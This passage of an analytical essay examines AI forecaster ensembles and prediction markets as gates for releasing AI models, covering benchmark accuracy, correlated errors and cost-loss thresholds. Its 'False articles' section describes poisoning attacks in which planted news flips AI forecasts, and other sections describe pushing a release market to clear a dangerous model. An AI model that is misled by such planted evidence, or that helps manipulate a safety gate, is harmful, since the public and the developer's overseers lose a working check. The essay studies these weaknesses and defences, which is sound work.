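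Larger systems also repeat the search, as *AIA Forecaster* does in the ten runs described earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into sub-questions, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to analyse their reasoning and produce the final number. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes a simpler system from xAI, which averages eight forecasts without further correction.

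*AIA Forecaster* finishes with the correction described earlier, which pushes low forecasts lower. By contrast, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) studied ensembles that never give a forecast below 5% or above 95%. This limit avoids terrible scores when an unlikely event happens, but it makes a 1% risk and a 5% risk look the same. A developer that used such an ensemble and lowered its threshold to 4% would never release anything.

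### Accuracy in late 2026

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the main public comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks it poses 500 questions. Half are market questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and counts of riots. The benchmark adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index,

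(1 − √adjusted Brier score) × 100,

on which higher is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets about 50. The April figures below come from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), and the August ones from Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis.

| Date and questions | Cassi's AI system | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, all | 67.9 | 70.9 |
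| April 2026, dataset | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| April 2026, market | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| August 2026, market | 76.6 | 75.6 |

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The superforecasters had answered the benchmark's questions only once, in July 2024, and their market score later fell by almost five points because newer questions were harder. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute also warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

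Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI bots the same questions in the same season. Wilson reports that in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The scale is logarithmic, so a 20-point deficit means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point deficit means 0.3% lower. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, including first, in a separate Metaculus contest. He works with a company that builds such agents.

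Busy markets remain hard to beat. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's best entry and the superforecasters beat the price when tested individually. The comparison is slightly harsh because the prompts showed prices ten days older, and many entries are basic models without search. Still, a developer with access to a busy market would gain little accuracy by replacing it with an average AI forecaster, though a thin release market would be much easier to beat.

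The time horizons in these tests are often shorter than the 90 days in the release gate. Metaculus's tournament questions resolve within a few months. Some ForecastBench questions run for a year, but the preliminary board on which 17 AI systems ranked above superforecasters can list a system after about ten days. The questions also concern public events, for which a system can find news and past frequencies. The risk from an unreleased model depends more on internal test results, which the developer would have to give the system.

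### How many opinions an ensemble contains

Averaging many runs of one model reduces the random variation between runs, but not the bias they share. This is one reason the mean of ten *AIA Forecaster* runs scored only slightly better than a single run.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates these two kinds of error. Small models estimated quantities they were unlikely to have memorised. The random errors in two answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03), so averaging repeated answers removed them efficiently. But different models tended to have the same biases. Across 15 models, the average correlation between two models' biases was 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 after adjusting for extreme values and the size of the quantity. On three of the four sets of questions, averaging across models hardly reduced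 the bias.

At a correlation of 0.6, twenty models are worth about 1.6 independent ones by the effective-number formula given earlier. The correlation estimates came from small models and did not concern future events, so 0.6 is only a plausible value for a release forecast.

Measurements on real forecasts are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models that could not search for news, and defined error as the forecast minus the outcome. The models were forecasting the same events, which raises this correlation even if they misjudge the probabilities independently. Suppose the right probability is always 8%, and two forecasters each miss it by about four percentage points, independently of each other. Their errors, measured against the outcome, would have a correlation of 0.98, because whether the event happens accounts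 for most of the variation. The correlation of 0.77 therefore implies that combining the three models would do little for their Brier score, but it does not measure how often they misjudge a risk in the same direction.

Choosing the most accurate models can make an ensemble less diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models may share fewer errors in forecasting than on a legal test, where one plausible wrong answer can mislead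 many of them, but the result shows that a large ensemble can add little.

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested which models are worth combining. They gave five models the same research on 113 Metaculus questions and tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them. The best combination used two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100, excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed most from the others'. The exact gains are uncertain because the researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence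 intervals.

Giving the models different evidence may help more than using different models. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) shows why in a simple case where every document adds an independent error. When five models each read four different documents, their average draws on twenty documents instead of the four it would draw on if they read the same ones, and the typical error is about 55% lower for the same amount of reading. The benefit shrinks if several documents repeat one press release.

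For the release gate, one model could read security tests, another reports of past incidents, and a third the plans for how customers will use the model under review. But the models would have to share their findings before giving a final forecast in order to notice complementary facts, like the software flaw and the customers exposed to it in the earlier example. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes research in which such discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models, but not among copies of one model.

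### When five models must agree

Suppose the developer releases a model only if five AI forecasters all put the risk at or below 5%. Each forecaster wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous models. If these errors are independent, all five fail together with probability

0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000 dangerous models. Now suppose that half of each forecaster's errors have a cause common to all five, such as a test report that omits a serious flaw. That cause is present in 5% of cases, and all five forecasters fail whenever it is. The gate then clears a dangerous model about once in 20 times, which is 5,000 times as often.

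A more gradual kind of dependence has a smaller but still large effect. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives forecaster j a hidden score

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j,

where U is a random influence on all the forecasters, ξ_j affects only one of them, and ρ is the correlation between any two scores. If a forecaster errs whenever its score is in the lowest 10%, the five fail together at the following rates.

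| Relation between the errors | All five clear a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hidden scores correlated at 0.3 | About 1 in 740 |
| Hidden scores correlated at 0.6 | About 1 in 95 |
| Half of the errors from one common cause | About 1 in 20 |

The developer couldn't easily find out which row applies to its gate. If the true rate were 1 in 95, a test on 300 dangerous models would still have a 4% chance of showing no joint failure, and no developer will have that many to test on.

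Requiring unanimous approval also holds back more safe models. If each forecaster wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, at least one of five independent forecasters will object to 41% of them. If half of those errors are common to all five, the figure is about 28%. When both missed dangers and wrong objections have common causes, replacing a single forecaster with the five-forecaster gate lowers the rate of missed dangers from 10% to 5% but raises the rate of needless delays from 10% to about 28%.

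Replacing one of the five with a forecaster whose errors are independent would help much more. If four AI models fail together 5% of the time and a panel of security engineers independently fails 10% of the time, all five fail together 0.5% of the time. The engineers would need to inspect the model being evaluated themselves, because if they only read the same test report as the AI models, their errors would have the same cause.

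### False articles

AI forecasters that read news can be misled by false articles. Zhang and Stadie tested this with an attacker who knows only the forecasting question and publishes one invented article. When they gave a model the article directly, 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had opposed the article's claim crossed 50% to agree with it. For stock forecasts, which predicted whether a price would rise or fall, the figure was 82%.

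Wide searches made the false article easier to find. The researchers rebuilt *AIA Forecaster* and xAI's system from published descriptions and let them search a frozen news archive. On stock questions, the rebuilt systems found the article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a system that searched once. The table gives the share of opposing forecasts that changed sides when each system did its own searching.

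| Questions | One search | Rebuilt *AIA Forecaster* | Rebuilt xAI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 30% | 46% | 57% |
| Stocks | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 16% | 22% | 26% |

Even without a false article, about 5% of forecasts on prediction-market questions and 17% to 20% of those on stocks change sides, so the stock results are weaker than they look. Each archive contained only a few thousand short passages, which may have made the false article easier to find than it would be on the open web. But Lu and Zhang's systems searched 17.4 million articles and still retrieved 84% of the false ones.

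Averaging ten agents gave little protection because most of them could find the same article. It helped more that each agent read about 22 passages, which made the false one a smaller part of its evidence, but this benefit depended on the model. When Zhang and Stadie ran both rebuilt systems with Grok 4.20 and placed the article in their search results, more than 90% of the stock forecasts that had opposed the article reversed.

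The models could not reliably identify the false articles either. When asked about each passage separately, they called 98% of the fabrications false, but also 46% of the genuine news. *AIA Forecaster*'s supervisor noted the weak sourcing in 29% of the attacked runs, but it rarely reached the high confidence required to change the forecast.

Both studies mostly count forecasts that cross 50%, whereas a release decision can depend on a change of two or three points. In one of Lu and Zhang's examples, their system raised its forecast that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95% after reading five false articles. Tether did not become insolvent. Their models were small, and much less accurate than market prices even without an attack, so better systems may not show such a large jump. But a rival who wants to block a release at 4% needs only a small part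 of that effect.

A good average score would not rule out an attack that lowers forecasts. When Lu and Zhang planted five articles arguing that each event would not happen, the Brier score of their strongest system improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177, because only 15% of the events happened and lower forecasts were usually better. Serious incidents are also rare, so an employee who planted reassuring articles about every model could improve the ensemble's record while getting the dangerous models released.

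Defences help against a few false articles but fail against many. Lu and Zhang made a separate forecast from each article and took the median, which reduced the effect of one false article to about three points and also improved accuracy when there was no attack. Five false articles still moved the forecast by 13 points because they often outnumbered the genuine ones. Accepting only well-known publishers worked until the false articles carried those publishers' names, so this defence also needs proof of where each article came from.

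Zhang and Stadie combined two defences. They used a model to remove suspicious passages and made separate forecasts from different parts of the archive. The combination withstood four false articles but not sixteen. It also discarded 39% of the genuine news, changed 29% of the decisions when there was no attack, and required 48 model calls instead of one. Developers can split the archive only if they control it, so a system that searches the open web can't use the second defence.

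A developer could check the origin of a fixed set of documents and give its ensemble only those, instead of access to the open web. The ensemble would miss recent news, and the developer would still have to ask who wrote the test reports.

### Copied prices and inconsistent answers

An AI forecaster that sees a market price may simply repeat it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompts (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). On 26 of 122 questions, the model's forecast matched the price exactly.

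A model can score well on ForecastBench by copying the market price. Dominus examined the benchmark's own basic models, which answer the same questions with and without the price. Their median score was 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. If they had submitted the price unchanged, they would have scored about 70.9.

Showing an ensemble the market price makes its forecast more accurate but less independent, and independence may matter more for a gate. Suppose an employee pushes the release market from 7% to 4%. An ensemble that would have forecast 7% on its own moves 80% of the way towards the market price, to 4.6%. The developer now has two forecasts below 5%, both of which depend on the same push. If the developer wants to use one forecast to check the other, it should hide the price from the ensemble and block searches that would reveal it.

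A model may also give inconsistent answers to related questions. It might put the chance of a serious incident within 90 days at 4% but the chance of no such incident at 91%, which implies a 9% risk. An answer of 3% for the first 30 days would imply 8.7% over 90 days if the daily risk stayed the same. Whoever words the question could then decide whether the gate opens. The developer can fix the wording in advance, ask several equivalent versions, and hold the release for review if the risks they imply fall on different sides of 5%. Consistent answers may still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every version.

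### Backtests that contain the answer

Before relying on an ensemble, a developer would probably test it on past releases. Such a backtest is misleading if the models' training data includes the outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested three models from about 2025 on questions that had resolved as early as 2019. It flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models gave extreme, correct forecasts. Without those questions, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242.

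That change can't be attributed to the leaks, because the test removes the questions on which the models did best. Their scores would get worse even if nothing had leaked. The human forecasters' score on the same questions also worsened, from 0.084 to 0.100.

Search results can reveal outcomes too. Publication dates are unreliable, since the articles in Lu and Zhang's collection carried dates from 1995 to 2029. Lu and Zhang instead used the date a web crawler collected each article, and confirmed that their systems retrieved nothing from after the forecast date. Zhang and Stadie removed passages that stated later outcomes. They also asked each model, without search, about 20 events from 2026, and every model answered that it didn't know.

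ForecastBench avoids the problem by using only questions about future events. A developer releases too few models to build a record this way from questions about its own releases. It could build a clean record from questions about public security incidents at many companies, though for a somewhat different task.

### AI traders in thin markets

AI forecasters could also trade in the release market, where they might solve the problem of research costing more than a correction can earn. In the earlier example, $1,000 of research required the market maker's parameter b to be about 104,000. If an AI agent can do the research for $5, b needs to be only about 520. With an opening price of 5%, the sponsor's maximum loss would fall from about $310,000 to $1,600. The employee could push the price in such a small market for about $290, but agents that check it every few minutes could make her pay repeatedly.

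Evidence that AI agents can trade profitably is mostly anecdotal. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats a founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even if the claim is true, an agent can profit without adding depth, which is the amount of money available near the current price. Agents add depth when they post standing offers and reduce it when they accept other people's. A sponsor who wants depth would have to pay for standing offers, as some exchanges pay human market makers.

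Similar agents could also make a large error look well supported. Suppose AI traders hold 80% of the money in the release market and everyone believes the risk is 7%. A false report that outside testers have cleared the model then persuades all the AI traders that it is 3%. Under the wealth-weighted rule described earlier, the price falls to

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 7% = 3.8%,

and the gate releases the model. The employee doesn't have to spend anything on pushing the price. If she buys No contracts before the report appears and sells them afterwards, she makes a profit, so the argument that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders no longer applies.

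This error would then be hard to correct, because a sceptical human would have to trade against all the agents at once, and the money that normally protects a market from manipulation would be defending the wrong price. If the agents instead noticed something odd and cancelled their offers together, the market would lose its depth just when the developer needed it. If they treated the current price as evidence, they might leave a manipulated price in place, as the traders who adopted the market price did in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation.

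AI traders therefore look more useful against neglect than against deception. A developer that wants them could subsidise agents built on different models, give them different evidence, and limit the share of the money that agents using any one model may hold. It should not count the market and its own ensemble as separate checks if both use the same models.

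## How probable the event must be before acting

The developer's 5% threshold follows from two costs. Suppose that holding the model back costs $1 million, mostly in lost sales, and that a serious incident costs $20 million. If the developer holds the model back, it pays the $1 million whether or not the model was dangerous. If it releases the model and the chance of an incident is p, it loses p × $20 million on average. Holding back is therefore cheaper if p is above 5%. In general, when protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, acting is cheaper if

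p > C/L.

Releasing a model with a 7% risk costs $1.4 million on average, which is $400,000 more than holding it back. An employee who gets that model released by pushing the price down to 4% therefore costs the developer that extra $400,000 on average. Mistakes closer to the threshold cost less because the two choices cost nearly the same there. Releasing a model with a 6% risk costs only $200,000 more than holding it back, while releasing one with a 30% risk costs $5 million more.

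Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. The model describes someone who faces a particular kind of bad weather, such as ice on a road, and can pay for protection beforehand.

L has to be the average loss, which can differ greatly from the typical loss. If 99% of serious incidents cost $10 million and 1% cost $1 billion, the average is about $20 million, and half of it comes from the rare disasters. A developer that used the typical loss instead would set its threshold at 10%, twice as high as it should be.

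### When holding back only partly works

Holding a model back may not prevent the whole loss. If the developer learns nothing during the delay and then releases the same model, it has only postponed the incident. A rival may also release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If acting removes only a fraction e of the expected loss, it saves epL, and the threshold rises to

p > C/(eL).

| Loss from an incident | Holding back prevents all of it | Half of it | A quarter of it |
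|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| $20 million | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| $200 million | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| $2 billion | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

If holding back prevented less than 5% of a $20 million loss, the threshold would exceed 100%, and the delay would never be worth its cost. In the other direction, a tenfold increase in the loss lowers the threshold tenfold. A market that trades in whole cents can't show a price below 1%, so it couldn't operate a gate at any of the thresholds in the last row. (A forecast that is unreliable calls for a further adjustment, which the next section covers.)

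A cheaper form of protection creates a second threshold. Suppose the developer could first release the model to a small group of customers, which would cost $200,000 and halve the expected loss. This staged release is better than a full release when the probability of the event is above 2%, since $200,000 is 2% of the $10 million loss it would prevent. Holding the model back costs another $800,000 and prevents the other $10 million, so it is better than a staged release only above 8%. At 5%, a staged release costs $700,000 on average, compared with $1 million for either a full release or a complete hold, so a gate that can only release or block would exclude the best choice.

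### Standards of proof

In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to trials. A court can convict an innocent person, with harm Di, or acquit a guilty one, with harm Dg. As *The Uncertainty of Proof* explains, if the probability of guilt is P, convicting has an expected harm of (1 − P)Di and acquitting has one of P × Dg. The court should convict if acquitting has the larger expected harm, which is when

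P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. This matches the usual standard in civil cases, where the side with the more probable account wins.

The release gate fits this formula if we measure each mistake by how much more it costs than the right decision. Holding back a safe model costs $1 million more than releasing it. Releasing a dangerous model costs $20 million, which is $19 million more than the $1 million cost of holding it back. The threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5% again.

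*Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) defends this approach for criminal trials. For illustration, Günther counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity. Wrongly imposing a 30-year sentence for murder is then ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. For shoplifting, which Dutch law punishes with at most four years and a fine, the threshold on the same scale is about 57%.

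In Günther's account, the threshold for conviction never falls below 50%, because a wrongful conviction fails to do justice and also punishes someone who doesn't deserve it. A release gate has no such minimum, because wrongly holding a model back is a smaller mistake than wrongly releasing it. The developer should therefore act on a probability far below what a conviction requires.

According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, Kaplan didn't want jurors to be given a single number, partly because the right threshold varies with the crime and even with the defendant. A developer's threshold should vary too, since a model for 500 testers can do less damage than one that hospitals rely on. But if managers can choose the threshold after seeing the forecast, they may set it just high enough to avoid acting, such as 8% when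 the forecast is 7%. The developer could prevent this by writing down its estimates of C and L before the forecast arrives.

### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about who should make this kind of judgment. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid it. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also quotes a statistics textbook that describes the usual significance levels, including 5%, as conventions without a rigid theoretical basis. The developer's 5%, by contrast, comes from the $1 million and the $20 million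 and would change if they did.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are rather than accept or reject them. Suppose tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe, the doctor may use it when she shouldn't. If the scientist applies the doctor's standard to everyone, the vet loses a vaccine good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports the 99% instead, the vet and the doctor can each decide whether to use the vaccine.

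Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% must accept the hypothesis that it is 99%, and so must again judge whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele much later revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

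With an automatic gate, a forecaster may change the decision directly by changing her answer, even though the gate seems to divide the work as Jeffrey wanted, with forecasters supplying the probability and the developer setting the threshold. If she thinks an incident would be far worse than $20 million, she has a reason to report 6% when she believes 4%. Jeffrey's doctor, by contrast, decides after receiving the number, so she can ask how the scientist arrived at it.

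Rudner's objection applies even if every forecaster is honest, because somebody has to choose how to combine their answers. In an earlier example, five forecasts had a median of 4% and a mean of 8.6%. Whoever chooses the median over the mean makes a dangerous release more likely and a needless delay less likely, whether or not they think of this as a value judgment.

The developer can still keep much of what Jeffrey wanted. It can choose the aggregation method for accuracy alone and put all its caution into the threshold, where others can see it. It can also publish the forecast. For example, a hospital that would lose $200 million in an incident and $1 million by waiting has a threshold of 0.5%, so it could refuse a model that the developer's gate had released at a forecast of 4%.

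### Aid released before a flood

Humanitarian schemes provide the clearest examples of gates in use. The table lists two schemes that GiveDirectly ran using Google's flood forecasts, and the Cuban hurricane plan described earlier.

| Scheme | Trigger | Lead time | Paid early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique, March 2023 | Forecast of dangerous river levels | 3 days | About $940,000 | No severe flood in the 11 villages paid, but floods in others nearby |
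| Kogi, Nigeria, 2024 | 20% of a community's area forecast to flood | 15 to 53 days before the peak | About $340,000 | All 53 communities flooded |
| Cuba, October 2025 | Hurricane forecasts reaching agreed thresholds | 5 days | $4 million | The hurricane struck |

The Mozambique scheme produced a false alarm and a miss in the same week. Staff could tell that Cyclone Freddy would probably hit hardest far to the north, but they could pay only the 22 villages they had enrolled in advance. A more accurate forecast would not have let them pay anyone else.

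GiveDirectly calls its approach "no regrets" because the money helps poor families even without a flood. Under the cost-loss rule, this benefit lowers the flood probability needed to justify paying. Suppose, hypothetically, that a $225 payment made before a flood prevents $300 of damage. If the money were useless without a flood, the charity should pay only when the probability of a flood is above 225/300, or 75%. If a family gets $180 of benefit whether or not there is a flood, the net cost is $45 and the threshold falls to 45/300, or 15%.

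In Kogi, GiveDirectly paid $105 each to 3,250 people before the flood peaked on 21 October. Another 1,400 people, about 30% of the total, had to wait until 24 October because of the identity checks mentioned earlier, so the gate failed them even though the forecast was right. The scheme had no false alarms, but this is weak evidence of the trigger's accuracy because every enrolled community flooded. Paying everyone in September, regardless of the forecast, would have produced no false alarms either.

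These triggers are river levels or flooded areas, so an organisation cannot compare them directly with C/L. It would first have to work out how often a severe flood follows a forecast that meets its trigger. If a flood had followed 3 times in 10, the trigger would correspond to a probability of about 30%, and the organisation could then ask whether 30% was the right probability at which to pay.

Early payment helps only if people have time to use the money. In the Nigerian state of Adamawa, more than half of the farmers who received early cash said they had used it to harvest early, raise storage barns out of the water's path and stockpile food, according to The Star's *Armed with AI and cash, Nigerian farmers act before floods* (2024). In Mozambique, however, people said they needed more than a few days. A longer lead time raises e, the share of the loss that acting prevents, and so lowers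 the threshold, but forecasts are usually less accurate further ahead.

AI models may ease this trade-off. Google says its Flood Hub can forecast floods up to seven days ahead, while The Xylom reports that Bangladesh's national flood centre forecasts water levels three days ahead. The International Rescue Committee has added Google's forecasts to the rules that trigger cash payments to 3,000 households in Adamawa, and Google's *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments* quotes one of its specialists on copying the approach in northern Kenya, which previously had no flood forecast data.

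AI models also forecast hurricanes, as Google's did before Melissa reached Jamaica. A more accurate forecast doesn't change how probable landfall must be to justify an evacuation if the evacuation's cost and the loss it prevents stay the same. But with better forecasts, officials will evacuate fewer towns that the storm misses and leave fewer people in the ones it hits.

### What AI developers' frameworks use instead

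No published framework from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI appears to use an aggregated forecast as a gate. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for what a model can do, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Staff write a report on the risks, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This is the same comparison as C/L, but the policy doesn't require anyone to quantify either side.

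The policy comes closest to using a forecast in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, if automated research is a plausible cause. The policy doesn't specify how probable the doubling must be for an expectation to count, or who should forecast it. In February, under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

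Other companies' gates also depend on capabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under these policies, companies test whether a model is approaching a dangerous capability, then apply safeguards, and halt if the safeguards are insufficient. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 summary, describes similar arrangements at all three companies, including a pause in development at OpenAI if a model reaches its "critical" level of risk.

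GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this unconditional promise, on the ground that the world may be no safer if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue. In the formula's terms, Anthropic was arguing that e could be close to zero or even negative. The argument may be right, but any developer can make it about any release. The policy makes some allowance for this danger by requiring the board and a separate oversight trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

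European regulators are considering aggregated forecasts, though not as gates for decisions. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports a proposal that developers estimate when their future models might exceed the highest risk tier their existing ones have reached. The European Commission may combine these estimates into an industry-wide forecast.

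*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a system much closer to an AI-gated decision. A public or independent agency would build forecasting systems on top of leading AI models and give them access to every major developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would forecast the chance of specific disasters over one to twelve months if current plans went ahead, and those probabilities would trigger regulation. The systems would have internal evidence that outside forecasters lack. But systems built on similar models and given the same evidence would probably share many errors, even if each made its forecast separately.

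### Losses without a price

The cost-loss rule needs a figure for L, and some people will refuse to put one on deaths or lost trust. But any threshold they choose implies a figure. If holding a model back costs $1 million and the developer does so only when the probability of an incident is above 5%, it is treating an incident as a $20 million loss. If an incident would kill ten people, the developer is treating each death as a loss of at most $2 million. Some managers who accept a 5% threshold would probably not accept that valuation.

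The developer can also apply the rule with rough estimates of the values. Jeffrey points out that only the ratios between the values matter, so the developer can ask how many needless delays it would accept to prevent one incident. Accepting up to 19 corresponds to a 5% threshold. If some managers put the loss at $20 million and others at $100 million, their thresholds are 5% and 1%. They all agree to hold back a model with a 7% risk and to release one with a 0.5% risk, and need to settle their disagreement only for models with risks between 1% and 5%.

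### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer can end a delay at any time but can't recall a model once the public has downloaded its files, which gives it a reason to wait that C/L doesn't include. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, by Jewson, Scher and Messori, extends the cost-loss model to people who can postpone a decision until a better forecast arrives.

Suppose the forecast for a model is 4%, but this is an average of two possibilities. There is an 80% chance that the risk is only 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 18%, and a month of testing would show which. Releasing the model now costs $800,000 on average. If the month costs $100,000, and the developer then releases the model only if the risk is low, its average cost is

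$100,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 + 0.2 × $1 million = $380,000.

The developer should wait to resolve the uncertainty, even though the forecast is below 5%. A second model might also have a forecast of 4% but no such uncertainty, and then waiting would be a waste. A gate based only on the forecast would treat both models the same way.

### Losses that fall on other people

So far the $20 million has included everyone's losses. If the developer would pay only $2 million of that, and its customers and the public would pay the rest, its own threshold would be 50%. A developer that followed its own interests would then release a model with a 40% risk to save itself $1 million, even though the release would cost everyone together $8 million on average.

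Delay can impose costs on others too. If customers also lose $1 million while they wait for the model, C is $2 million and the threshold should be 10%. A regulator is better placed than a developer to count both kinds of cost, which is a reason to let the regulator set the threshold even if the developer runs the forecast.

One objection to adding up everyone's gains and losses, raised in the MIT notes on Kaplan, is that it could justify convicting someone the court knows to be innocent. A developer following the rule could likewise approve a release that brings small benefits to millions of people but ruins a few who never agreed to the risk. Compensation would help people who lost money, but not those who lost their lives. A developer could address this by limiting the risk to any one group, regardless of the total benefit.

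### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If an incident would cost $1 trillion and a delay costs $1 million, the threshold is one in a million. If the loss has no limit, the threshold is zero and the developer can never release anything. *Mini-Lecture 8*, from a University of Utah meteorology course, lists small chances of catastrophe among the problems with the cost-loss rule.

Jeffrey describes the same pattern with gains instead of losses. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates thinks that people should seek knowledge even if they may never find it. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking, a chance of about one in a thousand of finding it justifies the search. Jeffrey compares this with Pascal's wager, which defends faith in God by the size of the possible reward. Such arguments are hard to limit to one side of a decision. Someone who wants the model released could reply that it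 might help to stop a pandemic, and the decision would then depend on two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

Another approach, the minimax rule, is to ignore the probabilities and choose the action with the smaller worst-case loss. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972) presents it alongside the ordinary cost-loss rule. Holding back the model loses at most $1 million, while releasing it could lose as much as $20 million, so a developer following the minimax rule would hold back every model, however safe. Jeffrey considers this far too cautious as a general policy. He accepts that maximum caution is sometimes right but says we lack an account of when.

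One plausible exception to the cost-loss rule is a loss from which nobody could recover. The rule gives the lowest average cost over many decisions, but a developer that releases 20 models with a 4% risk each has a 56% chance of at least one incident. The developer can absorb incidents that cost $20 million each, but not if the first one would destroy the company or do permanent damage to the world. To keep the total risk over 20 releases below 1%, it would have to keep the risk of each release below about 0.05%.

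Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about it in those terms. A prediction market would have been little use, since nobody could have checked whether a price implying one in a million should have been one in a thousand. They needed a physical argument that the reaction would die out. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that developers of the most dangerous models provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

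## How reliable the forecast must be as the stakes rise

The cost-loss rule compares the chance of an incident with a threshold, but the developer has only a forecast of that chance. If the forecast is noisy, the developer should partly discount it. The forecast may then have to be well above 5% before holding the model back makes sense.

### How noise moves the trigger

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates noise with two flips of a coin. The event to forecast is two heads, which has a 25% chance. A forecaster hears the results of two flips, but unknown to her, one is from an unrelated game. She says 100% if both were heads and 0% otherwise. When she says 100%, the true chance is 50%, because the real flip she didn't hear about may be tails. When she says 0%, the true chance is about 17%. Anyone who knew about the mix-up should therefore move each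 of her answers two-thirds of the way to 25%.

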